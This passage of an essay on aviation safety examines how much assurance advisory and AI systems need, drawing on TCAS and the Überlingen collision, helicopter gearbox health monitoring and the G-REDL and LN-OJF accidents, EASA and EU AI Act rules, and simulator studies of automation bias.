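If the time is short enough for a resolution advisory and the altitudes are too similar, TCAS selects a climb or a descent. When both aircraft have TCAS, their transponders exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The calculation is based on each pilot starting the manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerating gently at about a quarter of g, and reaching 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet a minute, with only 2.5 seconds allowed for the pilot to respond.

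Each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017), which covers the approval of TCAS installations, explains that this coordination depends on every manufacturer implementing exactly the same avoidance logic. Pilots who treat the instruction as one opinion among several are changing a plan that the other aircraft is already following.

The FAA's assurance requirements reflect this. Although the outputs are officially advisories, the FAA treats it as a hazardous failure condition if software gives an incorrect resolution advisory or fails to give one when needed. It therefore requires level B development, the second most rigorous level of software assurance in aviation. It also sets stricter limits on failures the crew doesn't know about than on those it does. The equipment may fail to work up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but a failure that would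 suppress an advisory without the crew knowing must occur no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both aircraft had working TCAS, and the Zurich control centre was handling both flights. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

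One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on another frequency.

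The aircraft were closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second. When TCAS issued the traffic advisories they were 9.94 miles apart, which left about 49 seconds. The rest happened quickly (times are UTC):

- **21:34:49.** The controller, who has just noticed the conflict, tells the Tupolev crew to descend and to hurry.
- **21:34:56.** The Tupolev starts down. At the same moment its TCAS calls "climb, climb" and the Boeing's calls "descend, descend". The aircraft are 7.11 miles and about 35 seconds apart. The Boeing's captain begins to descend within two seconds.
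- **21:34:59.** A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down.
- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats the instruction, then warns of traffic to the right. The Boeing is to the left.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it because of overlapping transmissions.
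- **21:35:24.** The Tupolev's TCAS calls "increase climb". The aircraft continues down.
- **21:35:32.** They collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft die.

Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS had directed the aircraft in opposite directions. The controller had told the Tupolev to descend and left the Boeing level. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided, so it would have passed well underneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from one crew following the controller and the other following TCAS.

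The pilot who twice questioned the descent was sitting behind the others and had no official function on the flight. Nobody in the cockpit replied that TCAS had priority. The BFU also noted that the crew, in continuing to descend, failed to allow for the complementary instruction that the other aircraft was very likely receiving. The crew had attended courses on TCAS and passed tests, but had never practised with it in a simulator.

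The BFU named the late detection by air traffic control and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the way the industry had introduced TCAS. The rules and manuals in force that night were incomplete and partly contradictory:

- The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left captains their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict.
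- Guidance attached to another ICAO document warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory.
- The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but required pilots to follow its advisories unless they invoked emergency authority.
- One chapter of the Tupolev's manual ranked visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. Another chapter prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory.

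A crew could find support in these documents for either choice, and had a few seconds to make it.

Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an earlier incident that had served as a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided after a trainee controller's instruction conflicted with a resolution advisory. Those pilots saw each other in time, but over Lake Constance it was dark, and the controller had directed the Tupolev crew's attention to the wrong side.

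### How the rules settled the conflict

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after the advisory. ICAO revised its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once the crew have reported the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the manoeuvre is over.

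That last rule depends on the controller knowing about the advisory, and the Zurich controller did not know. The BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft transmit resolution advisories to the ground automatically. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves against them and both are descending together, as they were over Überlingen.

The new rule took away most of the crew's discretion to disregard a resolution advisory, which was what made it advisory. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU found that the design of TCAS allowed only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which was to follow it. This is because checking the advice takes time that the aircraft need to separate. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft gains 25 feet of vertical separation every second, so a crew that spends ten seconds checking loses 250 feet of separation, and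 if both crews do so the loss is 500 feet. At night, crews also have little to check the advice against, because the other aircraft's lights reveal very little about its relative altitude.

Advice that a user has only seconds to act on therefore works as a command. A designer can test for this before a system enters service by comparing the time a user needs to check an output with the time available before the user must start responding. If checking takes longer, the user can only obey or ignore the output, and the developer should assure the system as though it made the decision itself.

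The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to offer pilots options, "never a fixed outcome", and to explain how they chose them. A TCAS resolution advisory offers one manoeuvre with no explanation, and international rules require pilots to fly it. Offering several options would have made matters worse over Überlingen. The associations' demand for equal certification standards fits the history of TCAS much better than their demand for options does.

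### Classifying systems by their influence

EASA's AI levels describe how the system and the user share authority. Other schemes are based on what a system can influence, which makes it easier to spot advice that affects safety indirectly.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety, published in 2024 by two international standards bodies. Functional safety covers equipment such as an emergency shutdown system, which brings a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The report sorts uses of AI into usage levels. A chemical reactor with a shutdown system can illustrate them:

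| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A model triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make such decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the shutdown system's sensors |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, which can (B1) or cannot (B2) then make automated decisions | A model helps engineers design the shutdown logic |
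| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model advises operators on temperature and feed rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation | A model forecasts the site's electricity bill from copied data |

Most advice to operators belongs in Level C, and its effect on risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose a reactor drifts far enough to need the shutdown system once every ten years, and the system fails one time in 100. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If operators follow poor advice from a model and the reactor drifts out of limits once a year instead, an accident would happen about once in 100 years. The advice would make an accident ten times more likely even though the model has no connection to the shutdown system.

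The report combines the usage level with a second classification, based on how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that existing functional safety standards can handle. Class II covers AI that those standards can't fully handle, but additional methods can supply the missing evidence. Class III covers AI for which no adequate set of methods is known. A simple decision tree might be in class I and a large neural network in class II or III. A level D use needs no special safety requirements, whatever the class, provided the separation holds.

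TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, which ISO and IEC were still drafting in 2025, has three parts that contain requirements, guidance and worked examples. Neither document can prevent people from using a model differently after it has been assessed. If operators begin to treat the absence of a warning from the level C model as proof that the reactor is safe, and check the alarms less often, they are relying on the model for part of a safety function that nobody assigned to it.

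The European Union's AI Act uses a legal category instead of a scale. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second part of the definition covers systems that nobody designed for protection. Neither part requires the component to make decisions. The Act's introductory text lists systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure, and such a system may only inform whoever controls the valves.

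The Act's strictest rules apply to an AI safety component only if it is classed as high-risk. In products covered by EU safety legislation, a component is high-risk if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system with a listed use is exempt if its developer shows that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. Because this exception depends on the system's influence, a disclaimer that its output is advisory would not be enough.

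As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Aircraft developers will meet most of the high-risk requirements through EASA's rules. EASA points to Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account.

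### What level A would demand of a neural network

If assurance follows reliance, some advisory systems will need the most rigorous level of assurance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work that would involve. The study was done by researchers from GE's aerospace and energy businesses and sponsored by the FAA, though it is not FAA policy. It examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system's output goes to the flight management system and autopilot, so it isn't advisory, but the same network could drive a display that shows pilots which way to steer. Pilots could check that display against the painted centreline on a clear day, but in thick fog they might have nothing to check it against, and an error could be almost as dangerous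 as it would be with the autopilot.

The network receives a camera image reduced to 8 by 16 grey squares and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. Its layers have 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by two outputs. If the first layer is the image itself, the network has about 2,300 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model. Its developers trained it on 179,327 flight-simulator images of one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under cloud.

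Even in this small task, performance depended heavily on the training data. A version trained only on afternoon images had a prediction error about 21 times higher at night than in the afternoon. Training on all four conditions reduced the error at night by more than three quarters, but that error was still at least four times the error in any of the other conditions.

Paul and colleagues base their safety argument on three properties. "Intent" means that the written requirements capture what the system should do. "Correctness" means that the finished system meets them in foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything in the system beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect. Each property rests on premises that need evidence. For example:

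- The training data must represent the conditions the aircraft could meet, including known variations in the images.
- The team must prepare images in exactly the same way during training, final testing and flight.
- The data for the final tests must be separate from the development data, so that the developers can't tune the network to pass.
- A safety assessment must identify how the network could fail, and a requirement on the network or on another part of the aircraft must deal with each failure.

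Innocuity is the hardest to show. There will always be runway images that the network has not seen, and it may misread one that looks normal. The network cannot detect such an error itself. The design therefore uses three cameras, each with its own copy of the perception system, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This protection fails if two networks make the same mistake, because their outputs match and there is no announcement. Networks trained on the same images could easily share a weakness, such as poor performance at night. Paul and colleagues present the threefold arrangement only as a simple illustration, and a real level A design would need evidence that the three systems fail independently.

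An input filter also helps less here than it would with the attitude displays. It rejects images unlike the training data, so the system gives no answer instead of a possibly false one. That makes the failure less severe for the attitude displays because pilots have a standby. On the runway, the researchers rate the loss of steering information from all three systems as catastrophic too. If unusual glare led all three filters to reject their images, the aircraft would have no guidance.

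The research leaves several questions open, including how to measure a network's failure probability as engineers do for a conventional sensor, how to test whether a dataset represents complex conditions, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. Until someone answers them, even this network of a few thousand numbers lacks a complete level A case.

### The cost of keeping warnings out of service

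This difficulty supports the main objection to tying assurance to reliance. If every advisory tool needed the evidence that Paul and colleagues describe, it would be years before more than a few learned systems entered service, and even an imperfect warning could have prevented some of the accidents in the meantime. The Aerospace Industries Association wants regulators to begin with lower-risk and safety-enhancing uses, and to learn from them before approving more critical ones. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications offer safety benefits that conventional methods can't achieve.

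Suppose crews notice 80% of unstable approaches by themselves. The Munich aid flags 53% of all unstable approaches. If crews noticed every flagged case and still noticed 80% of the rest, they would catch about 91% in total. The aid would then help crews catch more than half of the unstable approaches they now overlook, and keeping it out of service until it met a higher standard would mean continuing to miss those.

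The result depends on crews remaining as watchful as before. If they notice only 57% of the cases that the model misses, the total falls back to 80% and the aid provides no benefit. Below 57%, the aid makes flying more dangerous, although every correct message still looks like a success. The objection is therefore strongest for tools that add to existing checks and weak for tools that replace them.

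Developers can match assurance to reliance without building everything to level A. For TCAS, the FAA lets manufacturers separate the software behind resolution advisories from other software, such as that for the traffic display. They can then concentrate the most demanding work on the software whose instructions crews must obey. A developer of an AI aid could do something similar by using a learned model for early, checkable predictions and conventional software for last-second commands.

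The more serious practical problem is that reliance is hard to predict. Engineers can calculate how often a sensor will fail, but they have no comparable way to calculate how closely a tired crew will check an aid that has been right for six months. Developers also have an incentive to assume that users will check everything, because that assumption makes approval cheaper. A regulator that accepts that assumption may learn how people really use the system only after it enters service.

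## The view that reliance should be earned in stages

An organisation can't easily predict how far people will rely on a new system, but it can find out gradually. It runs the system alongside its existing method, compares the two, and lets more depend on the system only as its record improves. On this view, a system starts at the advisory stage because nobody yet knows how good it is, and it can move to the next stage once its performance is known.

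The case for this view is strong because keeping the existing method during the trial limits the harm from the model's mistakes and provides a check on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts wear in a pump that technicians already inspect every 100 hours. If the model misses a worn seal, the technicians find it at the next inspection. Comparing the predictions with the inspection results also gives the operator evidence from its own pumps in everyday use, which a laboratory can't fully reproduce.

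Under a staged approach, the operator could extend the 100-hour inspection interval to 150 hours, then 200, and shorten the interval again if the technicians found more wear than they expected. People who want AI only to advise might keep the 100-hour inspection however good the record became, while those who want full assurance first might wait years for methods that suit learned models.

The idea predates the current wave of AI. In *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, a presentation for the FAA, Walz (2012) suggested introducing health monitoring in a supporting role and promoting it to flight-critical status later, as an affordable way to let it mature. This approach needs flight-critical hardware, however, so a developer who hopes to have a system promoted may have to pay for part of the assurance at the start.

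### What the Safety Forum recommended

The Flight Safety Foundation's July 2026 report on its Brussels forum is a current statement of this approach in aviation. The Foundation calls it a discussion paper and says its points are not consensus positions of the participating organisations. Participants favoured staged deployment over waiting for complete certification routes. In staged deployment, a system's exposure to real operations grows only after it has performed safely.

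At first, an organisation would use the AI alongside its established process and compare the results. The most cautious version is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data but its output does not affect operations.

Before any operational use, the Foundation wants named owners for the model's performance, the quality of its data, human review, escalation and the follow-up of corrective action. Follow-up is easy to forget. For example, an airline's data team may maintain a model that flags risky approaches at one airport, while nobody is responsible for changing the procedure that causes them.

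A good record at one airport may not carry over to another. A model trained on normal approaches over flat land could misjudge approaches into a valley, where terrain forces aircraft onto a different path. The Foundation therefore recommends validating each model where people will use it. Performance can also drift at the original airport as aircraft, procedures or reporting habits change, so the organisation should track versions, schedule reviews, and decide in advance what would make it retrain or retire the model.

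Staff also need a fallback for outages, low-confidence outputs and contradictory results, and training in how to use it. Keeping them ready to use it gets harder as a trial succeeds. If technicians inspect a pump twice a year instead of every week because the model is reliable, they may be out of practice when the model fails.

The Foundation sets no figures for moving a system to the next stage, such as how many correct warnings it needs or how long a trial should last. Its participants rejected AI as a decision-maker in safety management, so reliance on AI increases with each stage but people keep the authority to make decisions.

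### How vibration becomes an alert

The helicopter industry has decades of experience with this kind of promotion. Operators in the UK and Norway began fitting health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to offshore helicopters around 1990. According to Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, people were already working toward the larger goal of maintenance credit, which is formal permission to let monitoring replace or change an approved inspection or maintenance task.

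The main gearbox is the most important part here. On one model of Super Puma, it reduces the engines' 23,000 revolutions a minute to 265 at the rotor. In its last stage, eight planet gears roll between a central sun gear and an outer ring. If the gearbox breaks up, the rotor can come off, and the crew can do nothing.

*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes how the system worked on one helicopter, G-REDL. It had 18 accelerometers, which measure vibration, on and around the engines, gearboxes and airframe. The system calculated each shaft's speed from a speed sensor and the gear ratios, then averaged the vibration over many turns of the shaft. A damaged tooth causes a jolt at the same point in every turn, so the jolt remains after averaging, while unrelated noise tends to cancel out. Averaging 100 turns cuts random noise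 to about a tenth.

This doesn't work for bearings, because their vibration isn't synchronized with the shaft's rotation. The vibration is also faint and fades with distance, and planet bearings are especially difficult because they travel around the gearbox as they turn.

From each cleaned-up signal, the system calculated condition indicators, which are single numbers that measure, for example, the energy in the vibration or how closely it matches a known fault pattern. Engineers set thresholds for some of them using fleet statistics. An amber alert meant watching the trend, and a red one meant investigating at once. The alerts appeared on a ground computer after someone downloaded the flight's data, usually once a day.

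Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a healthy gearbox's readings follow a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average. About one healthy reading in 740 will then exceed it. With 100 independent indicators, each read once per flight, that would mean a false alarm roughly every seven flights. On G-REDL, only about 19% of the indicators had thresholds, and none of those were for bearings.

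The UK made vibration monitoring compulsory in June 1999 for passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. The industry still regarded the monitoring system (HUMS) as a "maintenance advisory tool", and the manufacturer did not treat it as the main way to detect gearbox damage.

### The route to maintenance credit

Walz defines credit as approval for a HUMS application that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practice or flight operations. The applicant has to qualify the equipment, validate the credit and write instructions for keeping the system reliable in service. These requirements apply "end to end", from the sensor on the gearbox to the result that somebody acts on, including the computer in the maintenance office.

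The FAA's guidance is section MG 15 of its *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft* (2008), also known as AC 29-2C, which is still active. Lougee (2002), in *HUMS*, lists the section's key elements, including assessing criticality, validating credit and mitigating actions that can lower the criticality. In Europe, EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) has replaced MG 15 for vibration monitoring. The amendment covers the same topics and gives figures for several of the steps.

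**Criticality.** The applicant first considers what would happen if the system missed the damage. If failure of the monitored part would be catastrophic, the monitoring needs correspondingly strict targets. The targets can be less strict if an independent inspection gives at least one chance to catch the same damage, and less strict still if it gives two or more. EASA reasons that such measures "reduce the extent of reliance" on the monitoring. Here the staged approach is much the same as the view that assurance should follow reliance.

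**Evidence.** Direct evidence comes from service on the same or a similar helicopter, from tests in which damage develops naturally or engineers introduce it, and from trials in which they unbalance a part on purpose. Indirect evidence includes the technology's record elsewhere and models of how the vibration arises. EASA may approve monitoring that has no airworthiness role with little or no direct evidence, but it expects some for any credit. As a starting point, it suggests this many pieces:

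| Failure to be prevented | Complex, standard performance | Complex and enhanced, or simple and standard | Simple, enhanced performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Hazardous | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each piece is normally one test. An applicant needs a set of tests to show how the damage grows and a set to show that the system detects it, though one test may serve both purposes.

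To leave staff time to act, the shortest time between clearly detectable damage and failure must be at least three times the longest gap between data reviews. If a bearing could fail 60 hours after its damage becomes clearly detectable, staff must review the data at least every 20 hours. "Enhanced" performance requires at least six times the gap.

EASA recommends that a controlled introduction to service include at least eight helicopters and two operators, and last at least two years and 5,000 flight hours. During this period the applicant checks the assumptions behind the approval, such as that data arrive often enough and that technicians can cope with the alerts. EASA can also grant partial credit first, so a developer who wants to extend an inspection interval from 10 hours to 100 might begin with 30.

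However, unless EASA agrees otherwise, an operator can start using an approved credit before the controlled introduction is complete. The first credit is therefore based mainly on tests with damaged parts, which a long run of uneventful flights cannot replace.

Some 20 years after the first systems, the helicopter trade association HAI (2010) reported that nobody had yet successfully applied for credit. By 2024 there were approved cases, which the engineering body SAE International used as examples in *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, but it left applicants and regulators to decide how much evidence is enough. The idea has also spread beyond helicopters. In 2022 the FAA issued guidance on how commercial operators can get authorisation to use aircraft health data to meet maintenance requirements, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft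 Health Programs* (2022).

### What changes when an alert earns credit

For a system that only supplies supplementary information, EASA requires the documentation to say that the system provides no safety benefit and must not replace any existing safety task, even partly. In EASA's published responses to comments on the draft, one commenter objected that this "promotes a falsity", because extra data can prompt a repair before something breaks. EASA kept the requirement. The commenter is probably right about the benefit, but the blunt wording discourages operators from dropping an inspection because of a system that nobody has assessed for that purpose.

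Suppose technicians inspect a gearbox every 10 hours, and a credit extends this to 100. Damage that the monitoring misses can now go unnoticed for up to 100 hours instead of 10, even if the sensors, indicators and thresholds are the same as before. The operator also needs another way to check the gearbox when the monitoring is unavailable, and a limit on how long the monitoring may be out of action. For the most critical uses, the operator can't rely solely on an ordinary office computer to process the data without an independent check of the results.

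Once credit is given, evidence about the monitoring also accumulates more slowly. In 1,000 flight hours, the old schedule gave 100 inspections to compare with the monitoring, and the new one gives ten. The operator therefore learns less about missed damage, even though a miss is now more dangerous.

### The signs before the G-REDL accident

On 1 April 2009, the helicopter G-REDL was carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen when a planet gear in its main gearbox broke. The rotor came off and all 16 people aboard died. Jarvis and Sleight, who investigated for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, found that the monitoring had detected a sign of the damage eight days earlier.

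The sign came from a magnetic chip detector, which catches metal particles in the gearbox oil. On 24 March it registered 667 warnings, probably because one particle was just large enough to make and break an electrical contact. No alert appeared on the ground computer. The helicopter had flown for more than ten hours, about the capacity of its data card. If a card did not close down properly, the computer would receive its data but display no alerts.

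The next day's card worked, and an engineer found a particle 2.88 millimetres long on the detector. This did not seem unusual to him, because the rotor head had been replaced on 1 March and that job had left particles behind on other helicopters. The operator nevertheless planned to change the gearbox.

Meanwhile, engineers had telephoned the manufacturer about an odd vibration trend in another gear, and they mentioned the particle too. The manufacturer's specialist understood that the particle had come from a different part of the gearbox. Following the advice they received, the engineers compared the particle with descriptions in a general guide that had no photographs. They concluded that it was silver or cadmium plating, which the guide listed as "unimportant", and cancelled the gearbox change. They never used the procedure that would have required opening the module containing the planet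 gears.

The particle was a piece of the gear that later broke. The vibration trend that had prompted the call came from a fault in the ground software.

The engineers kept checking the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found nothing more in 31 flying hours. During the last flight, the chip detector registered another warning about three minutes before the first cockpit warning, but the detector was not connected to a cockpit display.

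A good record misled people twice in this case. Particles found after earlier rotor-head changes had been harmless, which made this particle easy to dismiss. Later checks were clean, which seemed to confirm the decision. But a ring of magnets inside the gearbox made the detector less likely to catch more debris, so those checks were less reassuring than they seemed.

The vibration monitoring never showed that the gear was failing. Investigators found that the software used the wrong gear ratios for some planet-bearing indicators, which made those indicators invalid. The lack of a warning, like the Munich landing aid's blank display, could mean either that all was well or that the monitoring wasn't working.

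### No warning on LN-OJF

Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, a closely related Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people aboard died. The same type of planet gear had broken. The FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma* reports the Norwegian investigators' finding that none of the monitoring had given any warning.

After the G-REDL accident, EASA had ordered more frequent checks of the chip detectors and the removal of the magnets. But tests showed that the detector caught only about 12% of the debris from the planet-gear module. If each particle has an independent 12% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of n particles is 1 − 0.88ⁿ, which is 92% for 20 particles but only 23% for two. The detector could therefore have a good record with bearings that crumble and still usually miss a gear that sheds very little metal. On LN-OJF,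 the crack grew mostly beneath the surface, where it produced no debris.

Vibration monitoring could not have helped either. The investigators concluded that its design could not detect this kind of fracture, so operators could learn nothing about it from years without an alert.

Regulators had also approved the gear itself based partly on its older certification and service experience, which they accepted in place of a newer assessment of how the part would tolerate damage. Airbus had carried the gear over from the earlier model, although the newer helicopter loaded it more heavily. Airbus did cut the gear's permitted life from 6,600 flight hours to 4,400. Investigators examining the service data found that none of the gears with one supplier's bearings had lasted that long, and only 10% of those with the other supplier's had.

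The record looked good mainly because people counted accidents, which were few. Technicians kept removing gears early, but nobody had analysed those removals systematically. An organisation that relies more on a system because of its record should also count repairs, overrides and near misses, since these are much more common than disasters and may point to the same weakness.

### Learned models of normal vibration

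In work for the UK Civil Aviation Authority between 2004 and 2009, GE Aviation developed and tested a learned method of analysing the same data. It modelled how all of a component's indicators behave together across a healthy fleet, and flagged flights that didn't fit. Jarvis and Sleight report that in two in-service trials it outperformed the traditional approach of setting a threshold for each indicator, and that it also found faults in the monitoring equipment.

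The accident investigators then asked GE to run the method on G-REDL's data. It found no anomaly related to the failure, and the broken gear's readings were well within the normal range for the fleet. A model can't learn to recognise damage that leaves no trace in its inputs, so even a better algorithm for planet-gear fatigue would need a sensor that can pick up the crack. EASA's rules for credit would reveal this problem early, because the applicant must first show that a repeatable, detectable vibration always precedes the failure.

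Another weakness of the trials was that GE could not obtain workshop reports on gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual readings or metal particles, so it often couldn't tell what an anomaly meant. Without such reports, running a new system beside an old one is of limited use because nobody finds out which was right.

Participants in the 2026 Safety Forum hoped that AI could reduce false alarms by separating important anomalies from harmless variation, but they also warned that a model might filter out deviations that matter. For example, a model trained on earlier helicopters, where particles after a rotor-head change were harmless, might have dismissed G-REDL's particle, as the engineers did.

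### What a trial without failures can prove

The main objection to earning reliance in stages is that the most important failures are too rare to appear in a trial period. The rule of three applies the earlier software-testing arithmetic to separate trials instead of hours. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

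A warning system's ability to detect damage can be tested only when there is damage to detect. Suppose a gear starts to crack once in 100,000 flight hours. To show that the monitoring misses fewer than 1% of cracks, an operator would need about 300 cracks without a miss, which would take 30 million flight hours. In the 5,000 hours that EASA recommends for a controlled introduction, the expected number of cracks is 0.05.

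Deliberate damage tests give faster results, but there are few of them. The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples, so the limits below come from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% exactly, where p is the miss rate and n is the number of tests. If the monitoring detects the damage in all seven tests, its miss rate could still be as high as 35%. With four out of four, it could be as high as 53%.

Besides the count, EASA requires engineers to understand how the damage grows, test under unfavourable conditions and allow several chances of detection. If each data review independently missed 35% of cases, three reviews in a row would miss about 4%. But the misses may have a common cause. If the monitoring can't sense a subsurface crack, for example, every review will miss it. Engineers also can't test for a type of failure that nobody has thought of, as was the case with LN-OJF.

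Updates make the problem worse. A model that has handled 3,000 cases without an error probably has an error rate below one in 1,000, but if the developer retrains it, that evidence is about the old version. Running the new version on the stored cases recovers some of the evidence, but won't show how users will respond to different outputs.

A trial is still very good for measuring what happens often. Five thousand hours should be plenty to discover that a system produces too many false alarms or loses data when its card is full. For rare and catastrophic failures, it is sensible to keep an independent check in place however long the clean record becomes. A staged approach is therefore limited for gearboxes, but it can go much further in work where good and bad results appear every day.

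### Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines

Choosing routes for airliners is an example of such work. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how dispatchers, who plan flights, came to use Flyways AI at Alaska Airlines, which became the tool's first airline user in 2021. Flyways combines weather, wind and traffic data, predicts conditions along the way and suggests routes that may be more efficient, but the dispatcher decides which route to use.

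Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, said it took a while to convince the dispatchers that the tool was an aid and would not "run rogue". They accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results, which came soon because the airline has about 1,500 flights a day. If Flyways made a suggestion for each flight, a fault affecting one in 1,000 would probably show up within two days.

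Dispatchers can't see how a flight would have gone on the route they rejected, so the airline's claims are hard to assess. Rose reports Alaska's estimate that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year, along with tens of thousands of flying hours. A Boeing 737 burns about 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons is only about 1,250 hours of flying. Rose does not report how often the dispatchers accept the suggestions.

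Air Space Intelligence, the company behind Flyways, has since won an $875 million FAA contract to build SMART, the national traffic-planning system. Alaska's experience is useful evidence that professionals will accept this kind of advice, but a single airline's experience would not reveal a problem that can arise at national scale. If a national system recommends the same detour to every airline, the detour itself can become congested, whereas rerouting one airline's flights around a storm leaves the rest of the traffic roughly where it was.

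## Whether people check advice before acting on it

A dispatcher at Alaska Airlines can reject any route that Flyways suggests, but this protects a flight only if the dispatcher notices that the route is bad. The view that AI should advise and people should decide depends on people checking the advice. In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to test whether people do this, and found that they often follow an automated aid even when the same screen shows evidence against it.

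This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A pilot who stops watching the airspeed because the Munich landing aid is blank risks this error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, as when a pilot abandons a good approach because of a false STABILIZE message.

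### The simulator experiments of the 1990s

In the best-known experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a non-AI aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

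Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives average scores that match the error rates Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported for the published study. As percentages, they are:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 59% | 97% |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 35% | No instruction to follow |
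| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

The students with the aid got about five more events right, so the aid was worth having if every event mattered equally. In a real cockpit, though, missing one engine failure would matter more than making many radio calls promptly.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Doubting an aid is evidently not enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

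*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights. According to Aviation Today, the simulator's displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting display showed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could look for five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

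The pilots had some reason to obey the message, because shutting down a healthy engine may be less risky than letting a fire burn. But obeying it broke their own rule. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so a regulator can't find out how carefully people check an aid just by asking them.

### Pilots, controllers and cadets with newer systems

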